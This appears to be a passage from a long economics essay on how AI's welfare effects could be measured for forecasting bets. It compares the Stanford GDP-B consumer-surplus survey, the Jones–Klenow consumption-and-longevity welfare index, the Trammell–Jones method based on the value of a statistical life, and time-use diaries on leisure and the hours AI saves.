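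The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that total surplus had reached $183 billion by July 2026, based on a survey of another 2,000 people. Higher valuations had accounted for most of the growth up to March. Between March and July, the average valuation fell slightly, and the total rose only because more people were using AI. The small fall could be noise, but the latest data show no increase in what AI is worth to the average user, despite several months of better models.

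### Why the average is ten times the median

The median user would have given up AI for $11.48 a month in March 2026. Multiplying that by the number of users gives about $16 billion a year, compared with the published total of $172 billion. The same calculation for July 2025 gives $4 billion, so the total based on the median quadrupled while the published total grew by half.

Consumer surplus is a sum over all users, so the mean is the right statistic in principle. But the team's own studies of Facebook multiplied the median by the number of users, partly because a few extreme answers can distort a mean. *The Digital Welfare of Nations* used this method to value Facebook in the United States at $137 billion a year. The $172 billion estimate for AI uses the mean, so it does not show that AI is already worth more than Facebook. Calculated from the median, AI's value was about an eighth of Facebook's.

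The mean also depends on the $500 cap. The published mean and median imply that β is about 0.41, so doubling a large offer reduces the share of people who refuse it by only about a quarter. Because β is below 1, the area under the curve has no limit, so the formula would give an infinite mean without the cap. Extending the same curve to $1,000 would raise the mean to about $200 a month and the total to about $280 billion.

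Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the cap conservative because 12% of respondents refused even $500. It is conservative for those respondents, but the fitted curve implies that about 17% would refuse $500. The curve therefore seems to overstate the share of people with high valuations, which pushes the mean up.

### Objections and replies

Nobody in the AI survey actually received $500 or lost access to ChatGPT, and hypothetical choices can bias valuations. The bias is not necessarily upward. Collis reports in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times higher when the offers were real. If AI is similar, $172 billion is too low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue that any bias should be much the same in every wave of the survey, so changes between waves are still informative. This helps with a forecast of percentage growth,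 but not with one about whether the total will pass $500 billion.

A sharper dispute is whether to use willingness to pay, the most someone would spend to get something they don't have, instead of willingness to accept (WTA). People usually demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The blogger stevenc81, in *What AI is actually worth*, cites a review that put the average ratio at about 7 to 1. Dividing by seven would cut the mean to about $18 a month and the total to about $25 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that WTA is the right measure for something people already have. According to the 2019 study of digital goods, people used to free services may also name a low price in protest when asked to pay.

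The blogger also points out that only about 6% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for a $20 monthly subscription. But most people can use ChatGPT for free, so not subscribing shows only that the upgrade isn't worth $20 a month to them. They could still want $124 to give up every AI tool.

An experiment with real stakes could measure willingness to pay for AI more directly. Participants in *PRISM-X* (2026) bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI assistants. The researchers promised to pick one assistant at random and sell access at cost price to anyone who had bid at least that much. A bid doesn't affect the price, so participants do best by bidding what the subscription is worth to them. But the bids measure the value of one assistant to someone who can still use the others, which should be much lower than the value of all AI tools together.

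Work use is a more serious problem for GDP-B. Almost half of the respondents in March 2026 used AI in their jobs. If an accountant earns more because AI helps her serve more clients, GDP already includes the extra output, and her WTA will include it again if she expects to lose income without AI. The researchers report that work use is associated with a median valuation about $9 higher, but they don't remove this effect from the total. In 2019, they had suggested that people valued search engines and email so highly partly because they need them for work.

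The blogger would also halve the total because people who lost AI could use search engines, colleagues and rival models instead. The survey already excludes rival models as substitutes, and respondents can account for search engines and colleagues when they answer, so a further discount seems unjustified.

When researchers add up the values of different goods, the total is too low if the goods are substitutes. Someone who can find their way with either a map app or an AI assistant might want only $5 to give up either one but $100 to give up both, so adding the separate answers gives $10 instead of $100. The total is too high for goods that are used together. A person might want $300 to give up their phone and $300 to give up mobile internet, but less than $600 to give up both.

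In his conference slides *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson (2025) adds up the value of 24 digital categories and gets $900 a month ($10,800 a year), or 18% of average income. He notes that this total accounts for substitutes within a category, such as two map apps, but not across categories. The medians for just eight categories in the 2017 survey add up to about $32,000 a year, roughly three times as much. The slides also give a median valuation of $25 a month for ChatGPT, more than twice the median for all AI tools a year later.

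The last common complaint is that people who answer online surveys for money may be unusually comfortable with technology, and that some now have chatbots fill in the answers. The researchers reply that they study only people who use AI and take the number of users from a separate source. They also used Prolific's bot detection and included a fictitious AI service in the survey, which nobody claimed to have used. These precautions are sensible, but they can't show whether Prolific's AI users value AI as much as other AI users do.

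### Who gets the gains?

Collis and Brynjolfsson argued in the Wall Street Journal that Americans gained $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, while four leading AI companies had US revenue of about $7 billion. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* quotes the passage. The 2026 paper compares its $172 billion estimate with worldwide revenue of $14.2 billion, a ratio of 12 to 1.

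That comparison counts only revenue from consumers, a figure the paper takes from a forecast by the research firm Gartner. But the surplus includes what people gain from using AI at work, often with tools that their employers buy. The blogger puts total US spending on AI in 2025 at about $49 billion, including $37 billion by businesses. The ratio of the $116 billion surplus in July 2025 to that total is only 2.4 to 1. If the surplus is calculated from the median instead of the mean, it is only about $4 billion, much less than the companies earned.

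Brynjolfsson and colleagues see their result as consistent with the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept only around 3% of the gains from new technology in the second half of the twentieth century. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* gives his estimate as about 2.2%. But Nordhaus measured extra profits, not revenue. An AI company that spends more on chips than it earns from subscriptions has revenue but no profit, so the share of AI's value that companies keep could be even smaller than the revenue figures suggest. If that share stays near 3%, most of AI's benefits will go to users, which is when GDP is most likely to miss them.

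### Resolving a forecast with a survey

Surplus can rise when GDP falls, as it should if a free AI tutor replaces paid lessons. But the survey covers only tools people could imagine giving up, so it would miss the value of a cancer drug AI helped discover, or of cheaper food from automated farms. The payment people would accept to give up a technology (WTA) can also rise because they have come to depend on it, as with WhatsApp, even if their lives haven't improved.

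The $500 cap leaves far too little room for a transformation. If all 206 million Americans aged 18–64 used AI and every one of them refused $500, the total would be

$500 × 206 million × 12 = $1.24 trillion

A question asking whether surplus would reach $1.5 trillion could therefore never resolve yes. The researchers' estimate for ten ordinary digital services in 2022 was already above the survey's ceiling. HSBC's *The billions of AI consumer surplus* projects $250 billion in 2027, which it says is 0.8% of US GDP. At that ratio, the ceiling is about 4% of GDP, so adding the survey's total to GDP could not by itself raise it by 15%.

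Random error is a smaller concern than the choice of method. About 270 people saw each offer in March 2026, which by a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about $12 on the mean of $124.50. The total could therefore be off by about $17 billion in either direction, more than the increase between March and July. Converting monthly values to yearly ones adds more uncertainty. In the 2019 working paper, people want about 10 times as much to give up Facebook for a year as for a month, while in *The Digital Welfare of Nations* they want more than 12 times as much. Multiplying the monthly value by 10 would lower the March 2026 total to $144 billion.

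Estimates from different years may already be hard to compare. Collis's slides date the $98 mean to a survey of 2,000 people at the end of 2024, with offers of up to $400. The 2026 paper dates it to July 2025, with fewer people and offers of up to $500. If the earlier calculation did stop at $400, extending it to $500 would have added as much as $12 to the mean, almost half of the later increase. Brynjolfsson wants to publish GDP-B every year and eventually every quarter, which would help, but a bet that runs to 2043 needs the team to keep asking the same question. As companies build AI into phones, cars and search engines, people may no longer know what giving up "all AI tools" would involve.

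A few participants can also change the result substantially. If the offers were spread evenly, about 33 people refused $500 in March 2026. If the national total were calculated with straight lines between the offers instead of a logit curve, one more refusal would have added about $760 million to it. Someone who had bet on the outcome might be able to sway it by recruiting only a few dozen friends to the survey.

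Brynjolfsson also hopes to supplement human respondents with language models. In a test, GPT-4 Turbo gave median valuations of Facebook that didn't differ significantly from those of 12,000 people over eight years. But a model that imitates past answers might well miss a sudden change in how much people value AI, which is what the forecast would be about.

Forecasters could avoid the infinite tail and the choice between mean and median by using the raw share of people who refuse a fixed offer. In March 2026, 12% of AI users refused $500 for a month without AI. Forecasters could predict whether more than half would refuse the same sum, adjusted for inflation, in a survey with real payments. The share can't exceed 100%, but it has plenty of room to rise, and every answer would count equally.

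## Welfare measures built from consumption, longevity and the value of life

A survey about giving up chatbots would miss much of what AI might change, such as how long people live or how many hours they work. Economists have proposed broader welfare measures that could include such changes, but most start from real consumption and share its faults. A method that Trammell and Jones published in 2026 avoids real consumption by using what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, though its results depend heavily on a few numbers that are hard to measure.

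### A life in France or the United States

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, imagine a person who will spend his whole life in one country, without knowing in advance whether he will be rich or poor, work a lot or a little, or die young. The welfare of France relative to the United States is the factor λ by which his consumption in every year of an American life would have to be multiplied to make him indifferent between the two countries.

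In the simplest version, a year of life gives utility

u = ū + log c + v(ℓ) − ½σ²

where c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of time away from paid work, and σ is the standard deviation of log consumption across people. Inequality lowers u because Rawls might turn out to be poor, and a lost dollar matters more to a poor person than an extra dollar does to a rich one. The constant ū sets how much it is worth to be alive at all. Without growth or discounting, lifetime utility is life expectancy, e, times u. Comparing France (F) with the United States (US) then gives

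log λ = u_F × (e_F − e_US) ÷ e_US + (log c_F − log c_US) + (v(ℓ_F) − v(ℓ_US)) − ½(σ_F² − σ_US²)

The four parts are the contributions of life expectancy, consumption, leisure and inequality. The figures for France are:

| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person, 2005 (US = 100) | 67 | 100 |
| Consumption per person, including government consumption (US = 100) | 60 | 100 |
| Life expectancy at birth | About 80 | 77 |
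| Hours worked per person per year | 535 | 877 |
| Standard deviation of log consumption | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Welfare (US = 100) | 92 | 100 |

The inequality part is −½(0.42² − 0.54²) = 0.058, which raises λ by about 6%. For their main results, Jones and Klenow replace this shortcut with household survey data broken down by age. In those results, lower mortality, lower inequality and more leisure each add roughly 10 points to France's score.

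Across countries, this measure has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person, but the typical country's welfare differs from its income by around 35%. Welfare also grew faster than income between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, averaging 3.1% a year compared with 2.1%, mostly because people were living longer.

AI could raise the measure substantially by raising life expectancy. Suppose a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, so that u = 5, and AI-designed drugs raise life expectancy from 80 to 88. The life-expectancy part is then 5 × 8 ÷ 80 = 0.5, and welfare rises by 65% even if consumption stays flat. GDP would include little more than the sales of the drugs.

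### What these measures take from real consumption

The consumption part still needs a deflator. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes a study in which two MIT researchers used AI to track product quality through nearly a century of Sears catalogues. American consumption of goods grew 10-fold between 1900 and 1990 when measured with existing price indices, and 39-fold with the quality-adjusted index. The difference of about 1.5 percentage points a year would carry over into Jones and Klenow's measure in proportion to the share of goods in consumption.

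Even with a perfect deflator, the measure would share the flaw that Trammell illustrates with the string quartets. It would also miss the benefit of the free AI tutor. If families cancel their paid lessons and spend less, c falls, and none of the other three parts counts what the children learn.

Researchers also have to decide what belongs in the index. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* summarises two later versions. In one, which adds incarceration, the welfare of Black Americans rose 3.5-fold between 1984 and 2022, while average consumption in the country only doubled. In the other, which counts a larger population as a gain, welfare around the world has grown by more than 6% a year since 1960, compared with 2% for consumption per person. The outcome of a bet that "welfare" would grow by 5% a year could therefore depend on whether a larger population counts as a gain, which is a question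 in moral philosophy.

In *Is GDP Becoming Obsolete?*, Hulten and Nakamura (2022) call GDP "an indispensable tool" but want to supplement it with "expanded GDP", which includes what people produce for themselves, such as meals cooked at home.

An accountant could treat lessons from a free AI tutor in the same way, but would have to choose a price for them. If a family switches from a human tutor to AI and keeps the same number of lessons, measured output stays the same when the lessons are valued at the human tutor's $50 an hour, but still collapses when they are valued at the few cents an hour that the AI costs to run. With either price, the lessons are added to a real total, so expanded GDP has the same path dependence as GDP.

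### Deriving welfare from the value of life

Trammell and Jones start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* gives an example. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more person in every 10,000, their VSL is $1,000 ÷ 0.0001, or $10 million.

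Write W for the utility that a person expects from the rest of life, with death counted as zero, and m for the utility of spending one more dollar. An extra risk of death r costs the person rW, and giving up x dollars costs xm. The most that the person would pay to avoid the risk is the x at which these are equal:

xm = rW, so VSL = x ÷ r = W ÷ m

VSL can therefore be high because life is good or because another dollar would add little to it. Rearranging gives W = VSL × m, and in growth rates

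growth of W = growth of VSL + growth of m

Nobody can observe m directly, but people's saving gives a clue to how fast it changes. Suppose a dollar in a safe investment grows to 1 + i dollars in a year, and people discount future utility at a rate of ρ a year. Someone who is saving the right amount gains nothing by moving a dollar of spending from this year to the next, which means that

m this year = (1 + i) × m next year ÷ (1 + ρ)

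Economists call this condition the Euler equation. It implies that m grows by about ρ − i a year, and so

growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i

Trammell and Jones set ρ at 1% and i at the Treasury bill rate plus one percentage point. They add the percentage point because investors accept a lower return on Treasury bills in exchange for safety and convenience. They also assume people can buy annuities, which pay an extra return to compensate for the risk of dying before spending the money.

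The formula needs no deflator, so errors in the price index don't affect it. VSL and the interest rate are both in current dollars. If inflation is two points higher and everyone expects it, VSL growth and the interest rate are each about two points higher, and the two increases cancel out. In the 1940s, for example, VSL grew by 10.6% a year and the interest rate was 1.5%, so W grew by 10.6 + 1 − 1.5 = 10.1% a year. After adjusting for inflation, VSL growth was 5.2% and the interest rate was −3.9%, which gives 5.2 + 1 + 3.9 = 10.1% again.

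The method also doesn't need a list of goods, because anything that makes life better should raise what people will pay to stay alive. That includes free services, cleaner air, political freedom and new kinds of music.

### Lifetime utility in the United States since 1940

For 1940–80, Trammell and Jones use estimates by the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who compared the pay of safer and more dangerous jobs in census data. They join these to the U.S. Department of Transportation's VSL for 2024. Slides from March 2026 give these annual rates:

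| Period | Growth in VSL | Growth in m (ρ − i) | Growth in lifetime utility | Level at end of period (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–50 | 10.6% | −0.5% | 10.1% | 2.7 |
| 1950–60 | 3.2% | −2.1% | 1.1% | 3.1 |
| 1960–70 | 11.5% | −4.2% | 7.4% | 6.4 |
| 1970–80 | 9.6% | −6.5% | 3.0% | 8.7 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | −3.9% | −0.5% | 6.9 |

The usual method applies a fixed utility function to real consumption. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, uses log(c ÷ 1,000), which treats life on $1,000 a year as barely worth living. By this measure, utility has risen only 1.9-fold since 1940. Trammell and Jones think the gap arises because new and better goods keep raising the most that people can get out of life, which a fixed function doesn't allow for.

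A second VSL series rises fivefold, but it assumes that VSL grows in line with income, so it shows only that incomes grew faster than one would have predicted from the interest rate. It therefore supports the sevenfold estimate less than the similar totals suggest.

More than half of the total gain, measured in logarithms, comes from the 1940s. The Euler equation is hard to apply to that decade because wartime rationing and controls on interest rates kept people from freely choosing when to spend. The result doesn't depend entirely on the war, though. Trammell finds that lifetime utility more than tripled between 1950 and 1980 even with a discount rate of zero.

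More strangely, the last row of the table implies that lifetime utility fell by about a fifth after 1980, even though Americans got personal computers, the internet and smartphones in that period. Trammell and Jones labelled the slides preliminary. The abstract of their June 2026 paper gives only the change since 1940, a rise of more than fivefold. According to Faster, Please!, the paper still joins the 1940–80 estimates to a 2024 government figure and still finds a five- to sevenfold rise, so that series probably still shows a decline after 1980.

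Little can be concluded from the decline, because the estimates up to 1980 are for men aged 18 to 30, whereas the 2024 figure is an official value for everyone. Trammell himself doubts that extending the series to the present is very informative, because different methods give such different VSLs. If the 2024 figure were 25% too low relative to the 1980 one, the decline would disappear.

### How much the assumptions matter

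The choice of interest rate can reverse the result. With the VSL series that follows income, lifetime utility in 2024 was:

| Interest rate used | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Plus 1 point | 5.1 |
| Plus 2 points | 2.2 |
| Plus 3 points | 1.0 |
| Plus 4 points | 0.4 |

Four extra percentage points turn the gain into a loss of more than half because they compound over 84 years. It isn't obvious which row is right, since a family with savings in Treasury bills and a family with credit card debt at 20% face very different rates, and the formula takes only one.

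The gain before 1980 is harder to reverse. Trammell replaced Treasury bills with a hypothetical safe investment that returned about 7% a year, doubling in value every decade. Even with no discounting, lifetime utility rose by 61% between 1940 and 1980, compared with 46% by the usual method.

The discount rate matters as much. Using the plain Treasury bill rate, Trammell finds that lifetime utility rose about 7-fold from 1940 to 2024 if people don't discount the future and 36-fold if they discount it by 2% a year. Dropping the assumption about annuities raises the slides' 5- and 7-fold estimates to 13- and 17-fold. Allowing for risk could make utility growth negative, and Trammell and Jones were still working on that problem in March.

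Even if all the inputs were right, the result might not mean that life had improved. W is the value of living compared with dying, so it also rises if people become more afraid of death. Trammell and Jones mention a loss of belief in heaven as a possible cause. People may also have changed their estimates of how dangerous certain jobs are. Trammell treats the result as weak evidence for each of these explanations, and for faster growth in utility.

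### A ten-year bet

Errors compound less over ten years than over 84, but they can still decide a bet. Suppose someone bets that lifetime utility will rise by at least 50% in ten years, with ρ fixed at 1%. VSL grows by 8% a year and the correct interest rate is 4%, so utility grows by 5% a year and the bet should succeed. Small errors give:

| Measured VSL growth | Interest rate used | Growth in utility per year | Rise over ten years | Bet |
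|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | 5% | 65% | Won |
| 7% | 4% | 4% | 49% | Lost |
| 8% | 5% | 4% | 49% | Lost |
| 7% | 5% | 3% | 35% | Lost |
| 9% | 4% | 6% | 82% | Won |

An error of one percentage point in either input changes the final level of utility by about 10%. To keep the error in VSL growth below one point a year, researchers would have to measure the ratio between the first and last VSL to within about 10%, which would be difficult. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026), in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life*, argue that taking the median of widely divergent studies falsely suggests consensus.

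The parties could write the interest rate and the discount rate into the contract, which would prevent a dispute but wouldn't make the numbers right. They could also set a higher threshold, such as a tenfold rise in ten years. That requires growth of about 23% a year, so an error of one percentage point would seldom matter.

However, thresholds from GDP bets can't be reused for welfare measures. With Trammell's logarithmic function, a 15% rise in consumption from $50,000 a year increases utility by less than 4%, and even a 30-fold rise doesn't quite double it. Doubling lifetime utility would therefore be an enormous change by the usual method, although by the VSL method it has doubled several times since 1940.

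Surprises are a more basic problem, and AI could cause large ones. The interest rate reflects only the fall in m that investors expected. Trammell argues that their errors should average out over many years if their expectations are unbiased, but a bet covers a single decade. Suppose investors expect m to fall by 3% in a year, but it halves while lifetime utility (W) stays the same. VSL doubles because it equals W ÷ m. The formula then gives 2 × 0.97 = 1.94, which wrongly implies that utility rose by 94%.

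W also measures what people expect from the rest of their lives. Lifetime utility could double if many people came to believe that AI would soon cure ageing, even before AI had cured anyone. It could fall while daily life was improving if they feared that AI would kill them. A version based on the value of a year of life would better suit a forecast for a specific date, but economists usually calculate that value from VSL and life expectancy, which adds another assumption.

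### Who publishes the value of life

Government agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated since) lists the official value as $9.1 million for 2012, $13.7 million for 2024 and $14.2 million for 2025. The series looks convenient for settling a bet because a public body publishes it every year.

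But the department hasn't measured anyone's willingness to pay each year. It reviewed the research for its 2013 guidance and has since adjusted the result only for prices and real incomes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* sets the income elasticity at 1.0, so a 1% rise in real income raises the real VSL by 1%. Put into Trammell and Jones's formula, the official series gives

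growth of W = growth of income in current dollars + ρ − i

A free AI tutor or a new kind of music would not change any term in this equation. The series would therefore miss benefits that the method is meant to include, and measured utility could fall if AI lowered people's incomes while improving their lives. If the elasticity were not 1, the agency would also need a deflator to separate real income growth from inflation before applying it.

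The official VSL rose from $10.9 million for 2019 to $11.6 million for 2020, an increase of 6.4%. Treasury bill rates were close to zero for most of 2020, so the formula would imply that lifetime utility grew by about 6% in the first year of the pandemic.

Reviews of the research can change the official value of a statistical life even more than income does. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) gives the original 1993 value as $2.5 million. The department's 2013 review set the 2012 value at $9.1 million, which means the value had grown by about 7% a year. Since then it has grown by about 3.5% a year. A single revision during a ten-year bet could easily outweigh any effect of AI.

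The Environmental Protection Agency's figure is older still, drawing on studies from 1974 to 1991 that EPA (2024) says may reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income". EPA also raises VSL for future years by assuming that willingness to pay grows with income (EPA 2025).

Officials can also stop using VSL. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026), EPA had used a value of about $11.7 million for each life saved by limits on fine particles and ozone, but stopped putting a dollar value on those lives in January 2026. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* argues that this abandoned decades of expert guidance. The decision shows that a series kept to justify regulation may not outlast a change of policy, although it didn't abolish VSL itself.

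World figures are even less suitable. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) report VSLs for 189 countries, from $45,000 to $18.3 million, but they calculated these values from income data. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* likewise gives base values and rules for adjusting them across countries and over time. Such figures are useful for judging a clean-air law in a country with no studies of its own, but they can't show whether people there have come to value their lives more for reasons other than income.

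### Choosing between the measures

Jones and Klenow's measure is the easier one to use in a contract. It uses ordinary statistics on consumption, deaths, working hours and inequality, and anyone manipulating it would have to distort several large surveys or death records. No agency needs to publish the index as long as the parties agree on the formula and the underlying data are still published. The measure suits forecasts about longer lives or shorter working weeks much better than forecasts about new goods.

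Even then, the formula would need to change if AI greatly extended lifespans. Jones and Klenow add up utility only to age 100, so their index would leave out the last 50 years of a 150-year life.

The VSL method is better at including new goods and has no such ceiling, but the parties would have to pay for new estimates instead of relying on an official series. The same researchers, or others following the same written plan, could compare wages and death rates across jobs at the start and the end of the bet. The plan would have to fix the regression in advance, because researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing it. Costa and Kahn had two preferred series, and Trammell used the one that rose more slowly.

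Estimating the value of a statistical life (VSL) from wages requires enough people in dangerous jobs. If robots took over mining, roofing and logging, or most people stopped working for pay, there would be few wages left to compare. Researchers could switch to surveys, or to what people pay for safer cars, but changing methods partway through could easily alter VSL by more than the 10% that decides the bet in the example.

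## Time diaries, working hours and leisure

If paid work collapsed, it would be hard to estimate the value of life from wages, but the collapse would be easy to see in time diaries. An hour is the same length every year, so statisticians can add up hours without a deflator. Coyle and Poquiz suggest time use as one way to measure AI's effects. They cite Ha-Joon Chang's argument that the washing machine changed the world more than the internet did because it changed how people, especially women, spent their time.

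### How a time diary works

The main American source is the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), which the Census Bureau has run for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) since 2003. According to BLS's *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 or over in 2025. They asked each person to go through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and say what they did and for how long. BLS assigns each person a day of the week in advance. Half of these days fall on weekends, so BLS weights the answers to make weekends count for two-sevenths of the total.

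Coders then give every activity a six-digit code within one of 17 major categories. Under their detailed rules, making breakfast for a child is a household activity and watching television with a child is leisure. If someone does two things at once, only the main one counts, except that interviewers ask separately about looking after children.

BLS publishes the averages the following summer. These are the figures for 2025, across all ages and all days of the week:

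| Activity | Hours per day |
|---|---|
| Sleep and personal care | 9.80 |
| Leisure and sports | 5.16 |
| Paid work and related activities | 3.32 |
| Household activities | 1.99 |
| Eating and drinking | 1.21 |
| Shopping and services | 0.69 |
| Everything else | 1.83 |

The series has two recent gaps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has no diaries for the 43 days from 30 September to 11 November 2025 because of the federal shutdown, and it gave the rest of the quarter extra weight to compensate. BLS's *ATUS Interview Data* (2026) notes that the 2020 estimates leave out 18 March to 9 May, when the pandemic had just disrupted people's routines. A crisis severe enough to change how everyone lives may also stop the interviews.

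Because a day has 24 hours, nobody can report more leisure without reporting less of something else. This makes time-use figures hard to inflate, but it also limits how much they can change. Even if all paid work, household activities and shopping disappeared and people spent all the time saved on leisure, leisure would only rise from 5.16 to 11.16 hours a day, which is slightly more than double and too little to fulfill a forecast that it would triple.

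### A century of leisure

John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would bring much more leisure within a hundred years. Ramey and Francis (2009) tested this for the United States by combining records of working hours, school attendance and housework since 1900. The average worker's week shortened from 53 hours to under 38 by 2005. But more women took jobs, so hours per person of working age fell by only five or six a week. People aged 25 to 54 worked as much in 2005 as in 1900. Younger people worked less but spent nearly all of the time saved in school.

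Overall, leisure rose by only four or five hours a week. Among 25- to 54-year-olds, it had risen by five hours by 1980 but then fell back to its 1900 level. People over 65 gained 14 hours. Lifetime leisure grew by almost half, almost entirely because people lived longer.

Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, found a "dramatic increase" in leisure between 1965 and 2003. Men gained leisure mainly by doing less paid work and women by doing less housework. In the working-paper version, Aguiar and Hurst compare the gain to 5 to 10 extra weeks of holiday a year and value it at 8–9% of consumer spending in 2003.

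The disagreement is partly about how to define leisure. Aguiar and Hurst's narrowest definition covers entertainment, socialising, relaxing and active recreation, while their broader ones add sleep and meals, and then childcare. Ramey and Francis mostly count an activity as leisure if people enjoy it at least as much as paid work. In a 1985 survey, people rated their enjoyment of work at 7 out of 10, playing with children at 8.8, general childcare at 6.4 and laundry at 4.8. Ramey and Francis therefore treat play as leisure and most other childcare as housework.

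Ramey (2007), in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?*, also argues that Aguiar and Hurst classified the same activities differently in different years. Correcting for this and for the less enjoyable activities removes much of the increase:

| Estimate | Period | Change in leisure per week |
|---|---|---|
| Aguiar and Hurst | 1965–2003 | Men +6 to 9 hours, women +4 to 8 |
| Ramey's correction | Since 1965 | Men +1 to 4 hours, women +3 to 5 |
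| Ramey and Francis | 1900–2005 | Everyone aged 14 or over +4 to 5 hours; ages 25–54 no change |

The blog Crooked Timber (2007) points out that most of the increase in leisure that Aguiar and Hurst found came between 1965 and 1975, and that most of their measures hardly changed after 1985.

If someone had bet in 1965 that men would gain five hours of leisure a week by 2003, good economists would have disagreed about who won. Someone in 1900 who bet that technology would transform the economy, and used the leisure of 25- to 54-year-olds as the test, would clearly have lost. Electricity, cars and antibiotics all arrived, but people in that age group ended up with the same amount of free time.

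### Valuing free services by the hour

Economists have also used time to put a dollar value on free services, a method Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow introduced in *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them* (2006). Americans spent about 0.2% of their budgets on internet access but around 10% of their leisure time online. An hour on a free website still has a dollar value because the user could have spent it earning money.

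A simple version of the idea treats the value of an hour, w, as the price. If a person spends h hours a week on a free service, and demand is a straight line, then

consumer surplus = w × h ÷ 2ε

where ε is the percentage by which hours fall when the cost of an hour rises by 1%. Goolsbee and Klenow estimated how strongly people respond by comparing high earners, for whom an hour online is expensive, with low earners. Someone who values time at $20 an hour, spends 10 hours a week online and has an ε of 1.5 gains

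$20 × 10 ÷ 3 = $67 a week

or about $3,500 a year. The shape of the demand curve matters a great deal. If ε stays at 1.5 however expensive an hour becomes, the surplus is w × h ÷ (ε − 1), or $400 a week.

Goolsbee and Klenow's own estimate was about 2% of full income, which counts the value of people's leisure as well as their earnings. That came to several thousand dollars per user. In *The Attention Economy* (2012), Erik Brynjolfsson and JooHee Oh later applied a similar approach to free services such as Facebook and YouTube and put the gains at more than $100 billion a year.

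This formula works tolerably well for things people use for their own sake, like videos or games, but it fails badly for tools that save time. Suppose an AI cuts the time needed to file a tax return from ten hours to ten minutes. At $20 an hour, the user saves time worth about $197, but the formula values the AI at only $1.11 because it bases the surplus on the ten minutes of use. If the next version takes five minutes, the estimate halves. The formula also values time at the user's wage, so if AI pushed wages down, every free service would appear to be worth less.

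### How much time AI saves

The survey in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) asks people who used generative AI for their job last week how many more hours they would have needed without it. If non-users are counted as saving nothing, AI saved 1.41% of US work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026. The second figure equals 52 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. *Does generative AI save time at work?* (The FRED Blog) reports that 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week, so the average user saved a little over two hours.

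The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports similar use in a separate survey. In it, 55% of workers had used AI on the job, and 70% of those, or 38.5% of all workers, had used it in the past week. Among these recent users, 31% reported saving one to two hours, 15% more than four hours and 10% no time, while 3% said they needed extra time.

In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 workers over the summer. The 9% who reported saving at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the time saved. The workers came from an online panel, not a random sample, so the exact shares are uncertain.

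All these figures rest on people guessing how long a task would have taken without AI. The guess gets harder as memories of working without AI fade, and it makes little sense for work that nobody would have attempted otherwise. The highest option in Bick and colleagues' survey is "more than 4" hours, which also limits the savings it can record. If everyone worked 40 hours and chose that option, and the researchers counted it as five hours, the measured savings would stop at 12.5% of working hours.

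Time saved with AI does not necessarily become free time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* (2026) found that six in ten AI users who finished tasks faster put the time into more and better work. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers in workplaces where almost everyone used AI said their employer now expected more of them, compared with 25% where only a few people used it.

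Much less is known about how much time AI saves at home. Coyle and Poquiz describe AI planning trips, managing personal finances and guiding robot vacuum cleaners, but they don't estimate the hours saved. They suggest that data from phones and household devices could help provide an estimate.

### Can a diary detect AI?

The ATUS currently cannot show who uses AI. Its codes describe what a person was doing rather than the tool they used, so writing a report by hand and checking one that an AI wrote are both coded as work. An evening spent talking to a chatbot would probably count as leisure use of a computer. That category, which includes games and social media, grew from 25 to 37 minutes a day between 2015 and 2025, but the figures do not show how much of the growth came from AI.

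The total effect is also too small for the diaries to detect. On an average day, 41.5% of people do some work, for about eight hours. Even if all of them worked exactly that long, a sample of 6,100 diaries would give the national average a margin of error of about six minutes a day. If workers had turned every hour that AI saved them into leisure, average working time would have fallen by about four minutes a day.

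BLS plans to add questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey for two years from January 2027. In a notice quoted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026), BLS says that no federal survey yet links people's use of AI to a detailed record of their day. In July, FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported that BLS still needed clearance from the White House budget office. The questions should show which activities people use AI for. But unless BLS extends them, they will end about five years before the deadline of MacAskill's bet, and even longer before Barnett's.

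### Chosen leisure and lost work

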